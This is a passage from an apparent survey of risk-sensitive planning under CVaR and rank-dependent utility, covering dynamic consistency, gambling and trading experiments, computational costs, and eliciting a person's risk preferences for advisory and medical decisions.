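A planner might still hope to choose the one-step levels so that a nested measure stays close to static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues measure closeness by the largest possible ratio between the two. This requires non-negative costs, but returns with a known maximum can be converted by counting the shortfall below it. For one-step levels α₁, …, α_T, the nested cost is at most

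max( 1, α / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T) )

times the static cost. The reason is that the adversary can multiply the probability of a complete path by up to 1/(α₁ · … · α_T) under the nested measure, but only by up to 1/α under the static one.

In the tree, the plan with B has a static cost of 100 − 50 = 50 and a nested cost of 100. The ratio of 2 is within the limit of 0.4/0.16 = 2.5. If every level is 0.05, the limit is 20 for two steps and 8,000 for four. A loss that occurs only when two independent events, each with probability 0.05, both happen reaches the limit of 20, because its nested cost is the whole loss and its static cost is a twentieth of it.

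Milder one-step levels remove this exaggeration. If their product is at least α, the nested measure never overstates the static risk, but it can understate it. Iancu and colleagues find the best levels for two-step problems in which every chance event has N equally likely outcomes. With α = 0.05 and N = 10, their formulas give:

| Requirement | Best levels | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Never overstate the risk | 0.22 at both steps | static cost up to 2.24 times the nested cost |
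| Never understate the risk | worst case at both steps | nested cost up to 5 times the static cost |

For any tree, they also identify the closest nested measure that never understates the risk. It assumes the worst possible outcome at every node that the process reaches with probability at most 1 − α. At α = 0.05, this includes almost every node after the first serious chance event. The measure has to be this strict because the worst fraction α of all outcomes may include only the very worst outcomes at a particular node. At α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 and the process reaches node D with probability 0.5, so this measure also values B at 0 and selects A.

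A good bound on the error does not guarantee a good plan. In the tree, several pairs of levels give these results:

| Level at the start | Level at D | Value of B at D | Choice | Nested value of the plan | Static CVaR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | A | 40 | 40 |
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 36.8 | A | 52.6 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | A | 70 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 60 | B | 60 | 50 |

The last three pairs have a product of 0.4, but only the last leads to the best static plan. The plan with the highest nested value has a static CVaR of only 40. A planner who tries several pairs should therefore compare the resulting plans by their static CVaR.

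Iancu and colleagues prove that even computing the approximation factor is NP-hard for general spectral measures. CVaR is easier because the formula above holds on any tree, but computing the largest factor by which a nested measure can understate the risk requires an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly with the number of steps.

### Using one family of models at every stage

Folding back a tree with RDU at every stage is consistent, but the resulting ranking of complete plans need not be an RDU ranking. A person who chose RDU because she found its axioms convincing may then violate them.

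Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, turn this concern into a condition that they call sequential consistency. If a person folds back a tree with models from one family, her evaluation of complete plans must belong to the same family. They do not assume given probabilities, and they allow the order of events to matter, so their earlier argument about swapping chance nodes does not apply. The condition affects each family differently:

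| Family | Where it may depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Multiple priors: lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions | every stage |
| RDU | last stage only |
| Betweenness: a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either | first stage only |
| Weighted expected utility | nowhere |

The restriction on RDU arises because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Suppose one branch yields x₁ or x₂, with x₁ higher, and an outcome on another branch rises from below x₂ to between x₂ and x₁. Folding back requires the trade-off between x₁ and x₂ to stay the same. The rise leaves the weight on x₁ unchanged, so the weight on x₂ must also stay the same. Repeating the argument shows that the weights on one branch never depend on outcomes on other branches. The first stage must therefore use ordinary probabilities.

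In the tree, a person who follows this rule takes the mean at the start and applies φ(p) = p² only at D. The plan with A is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · 40 = 70, and the plan with B ½ · 100 + ½ · 36 = 68. She chooses A, although static RDU ranks B higher. Her evaluation is still rank-dependent in Sarin and Wakker's broader sense, where weights attach to events and two equally probable events can have different weights.

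Multiple priors pass the test at every stage only if the set of distributions is large enough. Iancu and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a coin twice, where the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 and is the same for both tosses. The person pays 100 if exactly one toss is heads. At the start, the expected cost is 48 for either chance of heads, so she prefers the bet to a sure cost of 50. After the first toss, whatever the result, the highest expected cost is 60, so she prefers to pay the sure 50.

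The reversal disappears if she allows the chance of heads on the second toss to depend on the result of the first. The bet's highest expected cost is then 60 from the start. Sarin and Wakker use this enlarged set. But she is now guarding against a coin that changes between tosses, even if she knows it cannot. Nested CVaR enlarges the adversary's set of reweightings in the same way.

### Weighting functions that follow the market

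One could also let the weighting function change over time. Stomper and Vierø conclude from their near-impossibility result that researchers who accept RDU must either find other valuation methods or stop treating preferences as exogenous.

He, Strub and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria*, allow preferences to change in a model of investment. The investor starts with a utility function for the present. Her later utility and weighting functions must then fit together so that she never wants to revise her investments. He and colleagues prove that only two kinds of weighting function can meet this requirement. One is so pessimistic that she never invests in risky assets. In their market model, the other has the form

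φ(p) = N( N⁻¹(p) + (k − 1) · m ),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and k is the investor's own parameter, with values below 1 for pessimism and above 1 for optimism. The number m measures how well the market rewards risk over the period. It is the square root of the accumulated square of the market price of risk, which is the expected excess return per unit of volatility.

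Suppose the price of risk is 0.4 per year and k = 0.5. The investor then gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of 0.42 over one year and 0.34 over four years. She invests as an expected-utility maximiser would if the price of risk were k times its true value.

The weighting function therefore depends on the investor, the market and the length of the period. The method does not help an investor whose initial weighting function is φ(p) = p² or one of most inverse-S functions. He and colleagues also prove that, in the traditional setting with a fixed horizon, later preferences can remain rank-dependent only if the initial weighting function belongs to this same family, which Wang introduced in 2000.

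### When to use a nested objective

A nested objective suits a person who cares about risk at each step for its own sake. It also suits an organisation whose future managers will share the nested objective but cannot be bound by today's plan. They will follow the plan voluntarily because it remains the best from every later state. Iancu and colleagues object on practical grounds that a nested objective needs a measure for every future step, whereas a static measure takes a single level that people can understand and estimate from past choices.

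The case for redefining the objective is weaker when the planner replaces a person's stated static objective to save computation. For CVaR, the method with the running total solves the original problem exactly. For RDU, the original problem can be NP-hard, but the nested solution takes little computation to find, and the planner can calculate its static value before accepting it. A person who keeps the static objective but expects to choose differently later needs another approach, because changing the formula for today's plan does not change what she will want at D.

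## Should a plan hold when the person's preference changes?

In the tree with node D, the person with φ(p) = p² plans at the start to choose B, but prefers A once she reaches D. Suppose that she can also refuse to enter the tree and take 57 for sure. Her result now depends on how she deals with her own change of mind:

- A **resolute** planner enters and keeps to B. Her plan is worth 64 from the start.
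- A **sophisticated** planner foresees that she will choose A at D. Entering is then worth only 55, so she takes the 57.
- A **naive** planner enters because she intends to choose B, switches to A at D, and ends with a plan worth 55. She would have done better to take the 57.

*When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2021) traces this classification to a 1955 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. Economists usually call the resolute planner "precommitted".

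The three planners behave differently at the start only if the sure amount is between 55 and 64. If it is 57, the sophisticated planner would pay up to 7 for a contract that bound her to B. The resolute planner doesn't need the contract, and the naive planner sees no reason to buy it.

Foresight can also lead to a worse plan. Suppose that a fair coin first decides whether the person gets 100 immediately or faces the whole problem, including the offer of 57. By her preferences before the toss, the best plan is to enter and choose B, which is worth 81. The sophisticated planner takes the 57 when she reaches the offer, so her plan is worth 67.75. The naive planner enters and then switches to A, which is worth 73.75. The sophisticated planner does worse because she uses her foresight to satisfy the preferences she has when she reaches the offer, which are more cautious than those she had before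 the toss.

### What each planner has to compute

| Planner | Procedure | Cost in a decision tree under RDU |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | find the complete plan with the highest RDU from the start, then follow it | one NP-hard problem |
| Sophisticated | work backwards, choosing at each node what she will prefer there | polynomial |
| Naive | at each node she reaches, find the best plan for the rest of the tree and take its first action | one NP-hard problem per node reached |

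The resolute planner can use the methods already described for static objectives, such as branch and bound for RDU or the running total for CVaR. Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard apply the resolute approach to a different objective, the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

The sophisticated planner's algorithm is the idealised backward induction that Marthe and colleagues studied, with RDU as the objective. It can miss the plan that is best as judged from the start, but it correctly predicts what a person who cannot commit to a plan will do. Each end of the tree appears in at most one stored return distribution per level, so for a tree with n ends and h levels the algorithm stores at most about nh entries.

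Her algorithm also needs a rule for ties. If A paid 36 instead of 40, she would be indifferent at D, but the plan with A would be worth 52 and the plan with B 64 when valued from the start. Whether she should enter would then depend on how she breaks the tie.

The naive planner solves a smaller problem at each stage, so she solves ten problems over ten decisions. An observer who wants to predict her choice in every contingency has to solve one for every decision node, which is 349,525 problems in the ten-stage tree described earlier.

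### Should forgone outcomes matter?

The case against planning with RDU rests on three premises:

1. **Dynamic consistency.** The person's choices at later nodes agree with the complete plan that she would choose at the start.
2. **Consequentialism.** Her choice at a node doesn't depend on risks that she faced earlier and that have not materialised.
3. **Reduction.** At the start, only the probability distribution of a plan's results matters to her.

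Sarin and Wakker show that the first two premises together lead to folding back the tree. Adding the third leads to the independence axiom, which RDU violates. Peter Hammond made a well-known argument of this kind in 1988, but he used "consequentialist" for a condition closer to the third premise. Huntley and Troffaes explain that his condition requires two trees that offer the same set of gambles to have equivalent solutions.

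Someone who keeps RDU must therefore give up at least one premise. Using a nested objective means giving up reduction. The naive and sophisticated planners give up dynamic consistency, since neither carries out the plan that is best as judged at the start. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen instead give up consequentialism, for different reasons.

Machina argued in a 1989 survey that the risks a person has already borne can still count. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) describes his proposal as a way to remove inconsistency, which he considered undesirable, from these theories. At D, the person has already borne a 0.5 chance of getting 100. Under Machina's proposal, she keeps that chance in the calculation and compares 55 for A with 64 for B, instead of 40 with 36. She then prefers B at D as well, so she needs no self-control to keep to the plan.

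Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the daughter wins, the son asks for another toss, because his mother has said she prefers tossing to giving the treat away. She can reasonably refuse, since he has already had his chance. Machina's premise is that preferences that depended on the whole lottery at the start can still depend on it halfway through.

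Critics reply that only what can still happen should matter. Suppose two people at D have the same wealth, preferences and two options, but the branch they didn't reach would have paid the first person 100 and the second 50. Under Machina's rule, the first should choose B and the second A, although their possible futures are identical. Machina can answer that their situations differ because they have borne different risks. This explains why their original plans differed, but a critic will still ask why those past risks should matter to either of them now.

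Critics also argue that if the fairness of the procedure matters to the mother, then "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes. Expected utility can assign them different values, so the example no longer counts against independence. A good reply from defenders of RDU is that if every difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, then no pattern of choices violates independence, and the axiom loses its content. The redescription is also less convincing when the outcomes are money, because the person at D may feel no regret or disappointment about the lost 100 and still have RDU preferences over plans.

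In McClennen's account, the person can agree that A is better than B when considered afresh, but she still chooses B because she has adopted a plan and follows a personal rule of keeping to her plans. Heimer and colleagues note that he regarded resolute choice as an instrumental theory. The argument is that the resolute planner does better, since she gets a plan worth 64 without spending anything on commitment devices, while the other two get 57 and 55.

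The obvious objection to keeping the plan is that its purpose was to make entering worthwhile, and by the time she reaches D she has already entered. Switching to A can't undo that, and it gains her 4 by her current evaluation. A defender can reply that someone who always reasons this way could not have expected a value of 64 in the first place. This reply shows that being resolute is useful, but not that choosing B at D is rational for someone who judges an act by its own consequences. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate whole plans or single acts, which can't be settled from the numbers in the tree.

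The disagreement matters less when one person chooses a policy and a machine or a contract carries it out, because nobody then has to act against their current preference. The remaining question is whether to optimize for the person's evaluation at the start or a later one.

### How a stored policy carries out the plan

A resolute planner doesn't have to think about the lost 100 when she reaches D. For CVaR at level 0.4, the policy that tracks the running total has a remaining threshold of 100 at D, and B has the smaller mean shortfall below it. For RDU with φ(p) = p², the utility function that matches the best plan is a straight line between 0 and 100, so at D she only has to compare means of 40 and 60.

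In both cases, she maximises an expected utility over what can still happen, and she has no reason to revise her choice as long as she keeps the same threshold or utility function. Her later choices appear entirely forward-looking, which seems to answer the critics.

However, the forgone branch influenced the threshold. If that branch paid 50 instead of 100, the best plan for CVaR at 0.4 would choose A, and the threshold would be 40. The running total at D is zero either way. A critic can therefore ask why the person should keep a threshold of 100 once the branch that justified it is no longer possible. Storing the threshold makes resolute choice easy to carry out but does not justify it.

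### A compromise based on regret

Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard (2012), in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, look for a plan that is good from the start and gives the person little incentive to deviate later. They minimise the largest regret over the nodes of the tree. One can measure regret at a node as the highest RDU available from that node minus the RDU of continuing with the plan. In the tree with the sure 57, this gives:

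| Plan | Regret at the start | Regret at D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 57 | 7 | not reached | 7 |
| Enter, then A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Enter, then B | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The compromise here is the resolute plan. But if A pays 48 instead of 40, the plan with A is worth 61 at the start, only 3 below the best, while the plan with B has a regret of 12 at D. The method then selects A, which has a slightly lower value at the start but avoids a strong temptation later.

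A small regret does not guarantee that the person will keep to the plan. Someone who always takes the option she currently prefers will switch at D for a gain of 4, or even 0.01. The method suits a person who can resist small temptations but not large ones, or an organisation in which changing the plan has a cost. Without weights on the nodes, the method counts regret at a node she will almost never reach as much as regret at the start.

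The compromise does not make planning easier. Computing the exact regret at a node requires finding the best RDU achievable from that node, which means solving the resolute planner's problem for that subtree. Jeantet and colleagues provide a search procedure and test it numerically for optimality, resistance to deviation, and computability.

### The casino model

In 2012, Nicholas Barberis used cumulative prospect theory to model when a gambler leaves a casino. The gambler can bet 1 on a fair coin toss up to T times, and can leave after any bet. His reference point is his wealth on arrival.

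A small case shows how the three kinds of planner differ. Let T = 3, let a gain of x have value x^0.95 and a loss of x have value −1.5x^0.95, and use the inverse-S weighting function given earlier with δ = 0.5. If only one bet were available, the gambler would refuse it, because it is worth −0.18. With three bets available, his best deterministic plan is to leave if he loses the first bet, continue if he wins it, and leave if he falls back to zero. This plan is worth 0.13 because he overweights its small chance of winning 3.

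If he wins the first bet, the chance of ending with 3 rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and he no longer overweights it as strongly. Leaving with 1 is now worth 1, while continuing with the plan is worth 0.85, so a naive gambler leaves. If he loses the first bet, leaving is worth −1.5, and the best way to continue is worth −0.92, so he stays to try to recover the loss. Replanning at every step reverses the distribution of his results:

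| Final result | Probability under the plan | Probability with naive replanning |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| +1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 |

By his original evaluation, the result is worth −0.64, so he would have done better not to enter. A sophisticated gambler with these preferences foresees this and doesn't enter. He, Hu and colleagues report that Barberis's sophisticated gamblers never entered, and that his naive gamblers planned to stop after losses but stopped after gains for a wide range of parameters.

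Barberis found the best plan for five bets by checking every deterministic rule based on the time and the current winnings. For T bets, there are 2^(T(T+1)/2) such rules, or 32,768 when T = 5. When Hu and colleagues repeated the search on a desktop computer, it took 39 seconds for T = 5, 771 seconds for T = 6, and 27 hours for T = 7. They estimated that T = 8 would take 300 days.

They avoid this search by letting the gambler toss a coin, possibly biased, before deciding whether to leave. They first choose the probability distribution of his final winnings, then construct a stopping rule that produces it. The number of constraints in the resulting optimisation problem is roughly proportional to T, and they solved cases with up to 20 bets. The best rule depends only on the time, the current winnings and the coin, so a resolute planner again needs to remember only the running total.

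For Barberis's case with five bets, randomising hardly changes the plan. The two solutions differ at only two points, where the randomised plan leaves with probabilities of about 0.009 and 0.037 instead of always continuing. In the longer cases, every naive gambler who entered stopped after gains and never after losses.

Real casinos offer unfavourable bets. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, let the gambler win each bet with a probability p below one half and play for as long as he likes. The earlier method requires the mean of his winnings S to stay constant, which it doesn't in an unfair game. Hu and Zhou therefore track ρ^S − 1, where ρ = (1 − p)/p, because its mean does stay constant. The resolute gambler may still enter, because his exit strategy can give him a small chance of a large win. But he quits after a smaller fall from his highest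 winnings than in a fair game, and if the odds are bad enough he doesn't play at all.

### Planned and actual stopping

Heimer and colleagues tested whether people plan one way and act another. They began with records from 2013 to 2015 for 187,521 traders at an online brokerage, who mostly made short-term bets on currencies. The brokerage required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit when they opened a position, but they could later move the limits or close the position early.

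Forty-six percent of traders usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% usually kept the default of equal distances. After a loss, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. After a gain, they most often closed the position before it reached the gain limit. Allowing for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger.

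These records don't show what the traders believed about future prices, and the traders knew that they could change their limits. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 295 people, who could bet 50 cents on fair coin tosses. One group could bet once, another could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked, and a third had to set binding limits before deciding whether to start. Of the 99 people in the third group, 94 started. The share of people who started was 13 percentage points lower in the group that could stop freely, and at least another 20 points lower in the group with a single bet. That more people started when their limits were binding suggests that some people foresee their own change of mind.

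Among those who started with binding limits, 84% had set a lower limit for losses than for gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. People who could stop freely did the reverse: they were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The results changed accordingly:

| | Chance of ending with a loss | Chance of ending with a gain |
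|---|---|---|
| Binding limits (simulated) | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Free to stop at any time | 35.8% | 48.1% |

As in the three-bet example, replanning makes small gains more frequent but losses larger. Heimer and colleagues conclude that prospect theory fits this pattern best. RDU without a reference point can also predict a change of plan, but not one that goes in opposite directions after gains and losses. The experiment therefore supports Barberis's model more directly than the prediction that someone with φ(p) = p² will switch at D.

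Many people also overestimate their resolve. In another experiment with 149 people, some learned before starting that their limits would not bind them. They were about as willing to start as those with binding limits, but when they reached a limit, 80.7% overrode it and took more risk.

To decide whether the plan or the later choice reflects what people really want, Heimer and colleagues asked another 160 people, after the first bet, how much they were willing to win or lose in total, including the result so far. They again set larger limits for gains than for losses, by a factor of nearly three. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for treating the original plan as the standard and later departures as costly mistakes. In simulations based on prospect theory, a sophisticated gambler would pay up to 83 cents for a binding plan, more than the stake on a single bet.

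However, the question about totals leads people to combine past and future results, as they did when they first made their plans. Someone who thinks only the future should matter can object that this wording favours the plan. The answers show that people return to their original preferences when they think about the whole sequence, but not that they should think about it that way.

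## What does it cost to serve one person's risk attitudes for years?

Planning on another person's behalf for many years means solving her problem again whenever circumstances change. The adviser, human or automated, also has to keep a record of her results and learn her attitude to risk, which may change too.

### Operation counts

Suppose a problem has 100 states, 50 steps, 5 actions in each state and 10 possible next states for each action. Backward induction maximises the mean by considering every next state once, which takes 100 × 50 × 5 × 10 = 250,000 updates. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 20, the running total has about 1,000 possible levels, and filling a table that covers all of them takes 250 million updates.

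| Objective | Updates | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 250,000 | exact count |
| Entropic, one β | 250,000, each with an exponential | exact count |
| Nested CVaR | 250,000, plus 25,000 sorts of ten values | exact count |
| Static CVaR, every level | 250 million | exact count for the full table |
| Mixture of two CVaRs | about 250 billion | worst case: 1,000 gaps between the thresholds |
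| General RDU | about 10⁸⁵ histories in the full tree | worst case |

The full table for CVaR includes thresholds that are certain to be met or missed. Skipping them leaves about 128 million updates. For RDU, branch and bound may need far less work than the amount in the last row, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

At 100 million updates per second, the mean takes 2.5 milliseconds, static CVaR 2.5 seconds and the mixture of two CVaRs 42 minutes. An adviser who solves the problem again every day for ten years would need a total of 9 seconds of computing time for the mean, 2.5 hours for CVaR and 106 days for the mixture.

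Replacing static CVaR with EVaR to save computation can instead increase it. Approximating the best EVaR at level 0.1 to within 10 with the grid of β values described earlier requires solving up to about 2,900 entropic problems, or 720 million updates. That is nearly three times the computation needed to solve static CVaR exactly.

Doubling the number of steps doubles the work of optimizing the mean but quadruples the work of optimizing CVaR, because the number of possible totals also doubles. Li and colleagues measured the same quadratic growth for their quantile algorithm in simulations.

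### The choice of starting date

A CVaR level means little without a stated period. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single coin flip that would win 200 or lose 100, but would have accepted a hundred such flips. CVaR at level 0.1 produces the same pattern. One flip has a CVaR of −100, which is worse than the 0 from refusing. The sum of 100 independent flips has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500, so by the normal approximation its CVaR is 5,000 − 1.755 × 1,500, or about 2,370.

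Suppose the person can make ten flips a year for ten years, and has to accept or refuse all the flips in a period together:

| Period judged as a whole | CVaR at 0.1 | Choice | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | −100 | refuse | none |
| One year | −299 | refuse | results since the start of the year |
| Ten years | about 2,370 | accept | results since the first flip |

The sum becomes attractive at about 28 flips. An adviser who knows only that the person's level is 0.1 therefore can't tell whether she would want to bet. (The record is needed only if she makes further choices within the period.)

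The record also matters when one adviser replaces another. In the variant where the person earns 0 or 60 before reaching node D, a new adviser who applies CVaR at level 0.4 from D onward will always choose the safe option, even if the person has earned nothing. This lowers the CVaR of the whole plan from 50 to 40. To continue the original plan, the new adviser needs the remaining threshold as well as the level.

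The record must also include the person's initial wealth if she has a utility function such as √x, but not if her objective is CVaR.

### Learning a person's utility and weighting function

The adviser has to learn one number for CVaR but two functions, u and φ, for RDU, and a cautious choice could come from either function. In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way to separate the two.

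Suppose one lottery pays 1,300 with probability ½ and nothing otherwise, and another pays 1,000 with probability ½ and r otherwise. The adviser asks which r would make them equally good. A person with linear utility and φ(½) = ¼ answers 100, because ¼ × 300 = ¾ × 100. If the first lottery then pays 100 instead of nothing in its worse case, she answers 200. A different φ would make the steps larger or smaller, but for any one person each step would still add the same amount of utility. The adviser can therefore measure u without knowing φ. However, each answer is used in the next question, so an early mistake affects every later point.

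Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem (2016), in *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk*, add a shortcut. After two steps, the adviser asks her what chance p* of getting 200 is as good as 100 for sure. Since 100 lies halfway between 0 and 200 in utility, φ(p*) must be ½. From then on, the adviser can find the utility midpoint of any two prizes by asking what sure amount she finds as good as a p* chance of the larger prize and otherwise the smaller.

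Once u is known, the adviser can ask whether she prefers a sure x or a chance p of the top prize. If the top prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, her answer shows whether φ(p) is above or below u(x). Locating φ to within 0.01 at one probability takes seven questions, so nine probabilities could take 63.

Perny and colleagues need far fewer questions because they stop as soon as they know which option is best. They write φ as a weighted sum of five fixed increasing curves, which leaves only five weights to learn. RDU is linear in these weights, so each answer adds one linear inequality. (The weights must also sum to one, a condition missing from the printed linear program, which would otherwise have no finite maximum.) The procedure then works as follows:

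1. For each lottery, find the most she could lose by choosing it instead of a rival, given every φ that fits her answers so far.
2. Take the lottery for which this loss is smallest, and ask her to compare it with the rival that causes the loss.
3. Remove the one she likes less, and repeat until the possible loss is small enough.

In simulations, this method found the best of 1,000 lotteries after about 10 questions, and 15 in the worst case. With 2,000 lotteries, it took fewer than 10 more questions. Stopping slightly early saved at least a third of the questions with little effect on the recommendation.

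The simulated person had a known linear utility function and never made a mistake. If a real person's answers are each wrong one time in ten, independently, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 35%. One wrong answer can exclude the true φ or remove the best lottery, and the procedure cannot restore it.

### Questions about whole plans

A decision tree can contain too many plans to list each one as a lottery. For expected utility, *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny) combines questions with backward induction. At each decision node, the algorithm discards options that cannot be best under any utility function that fits the person's answers. It then asks about single outcomes until it can safely keep just one option.

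On trees of depth 18, with more than 10¹⁵³ plans, the algorithm needed an average of 23 questions and 65 seconds. The tolerated loss was fairly large, at a tenth of the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes. Halving it raised the average to 27 questions.

Benabbou and Perny also tested a method that first computes every plan that could be best, and only then asks questions. At depth 12, with the smaller tolerance, it needed 12 questions instead of 22, but it took 35 minutes instead of about one second. An adviser can therefore save some of the person's time by using much more computing time.

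Their algorithm does not work for RDU, because backward induction can then discard the best option. An adviser could instead prepare a list of promising complete plans and use Perny and colleagues' procedure to choose among them, but the best plan might not be on the list.

### Unstable answers

A system that serves someone for years also has to ask about their risk attitudes more than once. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Self-reports, such as how willing people say they are to take risks or how often they say they take them, were more stable over time than behavioural measures, although the pattern varied with age and the kind of risk. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another.

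To use RDU, an adviser has to estimate the weighting function φ from a person's choices between lotteries, which are among the less stable measures of risk attitudes. A statement such as "I avoid risks with money" is more stable but doesn't determine φ. When new answers differ from old ones, the adviser also can't easily tell whether the person has changed or has answered inconsistently.

### How errors in φ change the plan

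If the estimated φ is within ε of the true one at every probability, each plan's estimated value is off by at most ε times the range of utilities. The plan that looks best is then at most twice this amount below the true optimum. In the tree with node D, the range is 100 and B leads by 9, so an error in φ of up to 0.04 cannot change the choice.

Some kinds of error can be much larger without changing the choice there. If φ(p) = pᵏ, B remains best until k reaches about 3.6. But an adviser who assumes k = 2 when the true value is 4 will choose B, which is worth 41.0 to the person being advised, instead of A, which is worth 43.8.

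An example from Mirzanejad and colleagues is more delicate. A protective plan returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, while a bold plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise:

| Objective | Protective plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (k = 1) | 18.7 | 26.0 |
| RDU, k = 2 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 7 | −100 |

The two RDU values cross at k ≈ 1.63, so measuring k as 1.5 or 1.8 leads to different plans. Near the crossing, the wrong plan loses very little. At k = 2 the loss is 4, but for someone who cares about CVaR at level 0.1, the same mistake loses 107. Mistaking one kind of objective for another can therefore be much worse than a small parameter error in the right kind.

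A person's attitude to rare disasters is especially hard to measure. Under the inverse-S weighting function from cumulative prospect theory, an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 0.42 if the exponent is 0.61 and 0.46 if it is 0.7, a difference that a few questions could easily miss. But a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 0.088 with the lower exponent and 0.052 with the higher one. An adviser who asks only about even chances could therefore misjudge by a large factor how much the person would pay for insurance.

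### Surgery or medical treatment

An application to health technology assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of treatments, shows how much a parameter of φ can matter. Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, adapts a textbook choice between surgery and medical treatment. Each quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to a year in full health, counts as 1,000, and the cost of treatment is subtracted. The following inputs reproduce the published values:

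| Result | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 18,500 with probability 0.35 | 18,700 with probability 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 13,300 with probability 0.40 | 13,500 with probability 0.40 |
| Bad | 8,000 with probability 0.25 | 8,200 with probability 0.50 |

Surgery costs 200 more than medical treatment but has much better odds, so its mean is higher (13,795 against 11,370). When Smith applies the inverse-S function with an exponent of 0.25, medical treatment scores slightly higher (9,282 against 9,203). Smith thinks such reversals can explain why doctors keep using standard treatments when better ones exist, and that health systems could pay doctors to accept the risk.

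The reversal depends on an invalid weighting function. Perny and colleagues give this formula only for exponents above 0.28, because below roughly that value the weight does not always increase with probability. At an exponent of 0.25, a 0.10 chance of a good result gets slightly more weight than a 0.35 chance. At the commonly used exponent of 0.61, surgery is worth about 12,800 and medical treatment about 11,400, and surgery has the higher value for every exponent from 0.28 to 1.

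Smith's compensation figures also need correcting. They show no payment when a life year is worth 1,000, where the two models differ, and positive payments from 3,000 upwards, where surgery is already the better choice under both. An analyst could still use the method with better inputs, and Smith is right that the analyst must choose between weighting each chance event separately and weighting the final distribution. Smith chooses the second, which is the static objective.

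An analyst also has to decide whose risk counts. Good and bad results largely cancel for a health service that treats thousands of patients, as they do for the person who accepts a hundred flips. But each patient faces the decision once, and other patients' good results don't make up for that patient's bad one.

### When to start HIV treatment

Li and colleagues applied their quantile method to the decision of when a patient should start a lifelong treatment. The treatment strengthens the immune system, but their model assumes that it also raises the long-term risk of heart disease. Every six months, an untreated patient either starts treatment or waits. The model covers women in the United States aged 20 to 90 and tracks age, time on treatment, and CD4 cell count (a measure of immune strength), which is divided into seven bands. The return is the patient's total quality-adjusted life years.

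The computed policies for the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles all delay treatment for older patients and for those with high cell counts. Patients who aim for a higher quantile start sooner. For example, a risk-averse 60-year-old with a count of 200 waits, while a less risk-averse woman of the same age and count starts treatment.

To test whether the quantile objective was worthwhile, Li and colleagues simulated a 20-year-old woman's life 50,000 times under the policy that maximises the mean. They compared the quantiles of her results with the best achievable ones and found a larger gap at high quantiles than at low ones. In this case, maximising the mean was a better substitute for a cautious patient's objective than for a bold patient's.

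The policies were unstable near the points where the advice changes, so small changes in age or cell count could reverse the advice more than once. Li and colleagues suggest that the rewards or transition probabilities may cause this. The results also depend on the assumed heart risks, and they are not a guide to treatment because the World Health Organization has recommended treatment for everyone with HIV since 2015, whatever their cell count.

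### What an adviser can reuse

When the person's attitude changes but her circumstances don't, the adviser may be able to reuse much of the earlier work:

| Objective and change | What can be reused | New work in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, new α | the whole table | compare 1,000 thresholds |
| VaR, new level | the whole table | about ten look-ups |
| Entropic, new β | the list of policies, if computed for every β | find the right interval |
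| Nested CVaR, new α | nothing | 250,000 updates |
| Mean plus CVaR, new weights | nothing | 250 million updates |
| General RDU, new φ | stored return distributions and an upper bound | no useful limit known |

The CVaR table also covers every later state and time, so the person can move her starting date to today without a new backward pass. But if the transition probabilities or rewards change, the adviser has to recompute all of these tables.

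For the entropic measure, a small change in the risk parameter β usually requires no new plan. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how far β can move before the optimal policy changes. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and any other action would lower the entropic value by at least 0.1 per remaining step, the policy stays optimal when β changes by up to 5%. When the policy changes, it typically changes in only one state at one time step. The paper's algorithm uses this structure to find all the optimal policies without a fine grid of β values.

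For RDU, the adviser can store the return distributions of, say, 1,000 good plans. Evaluating them all under a new φ takes about a million multiplications. This finds the best stored plan, which may not be the best plan overall.

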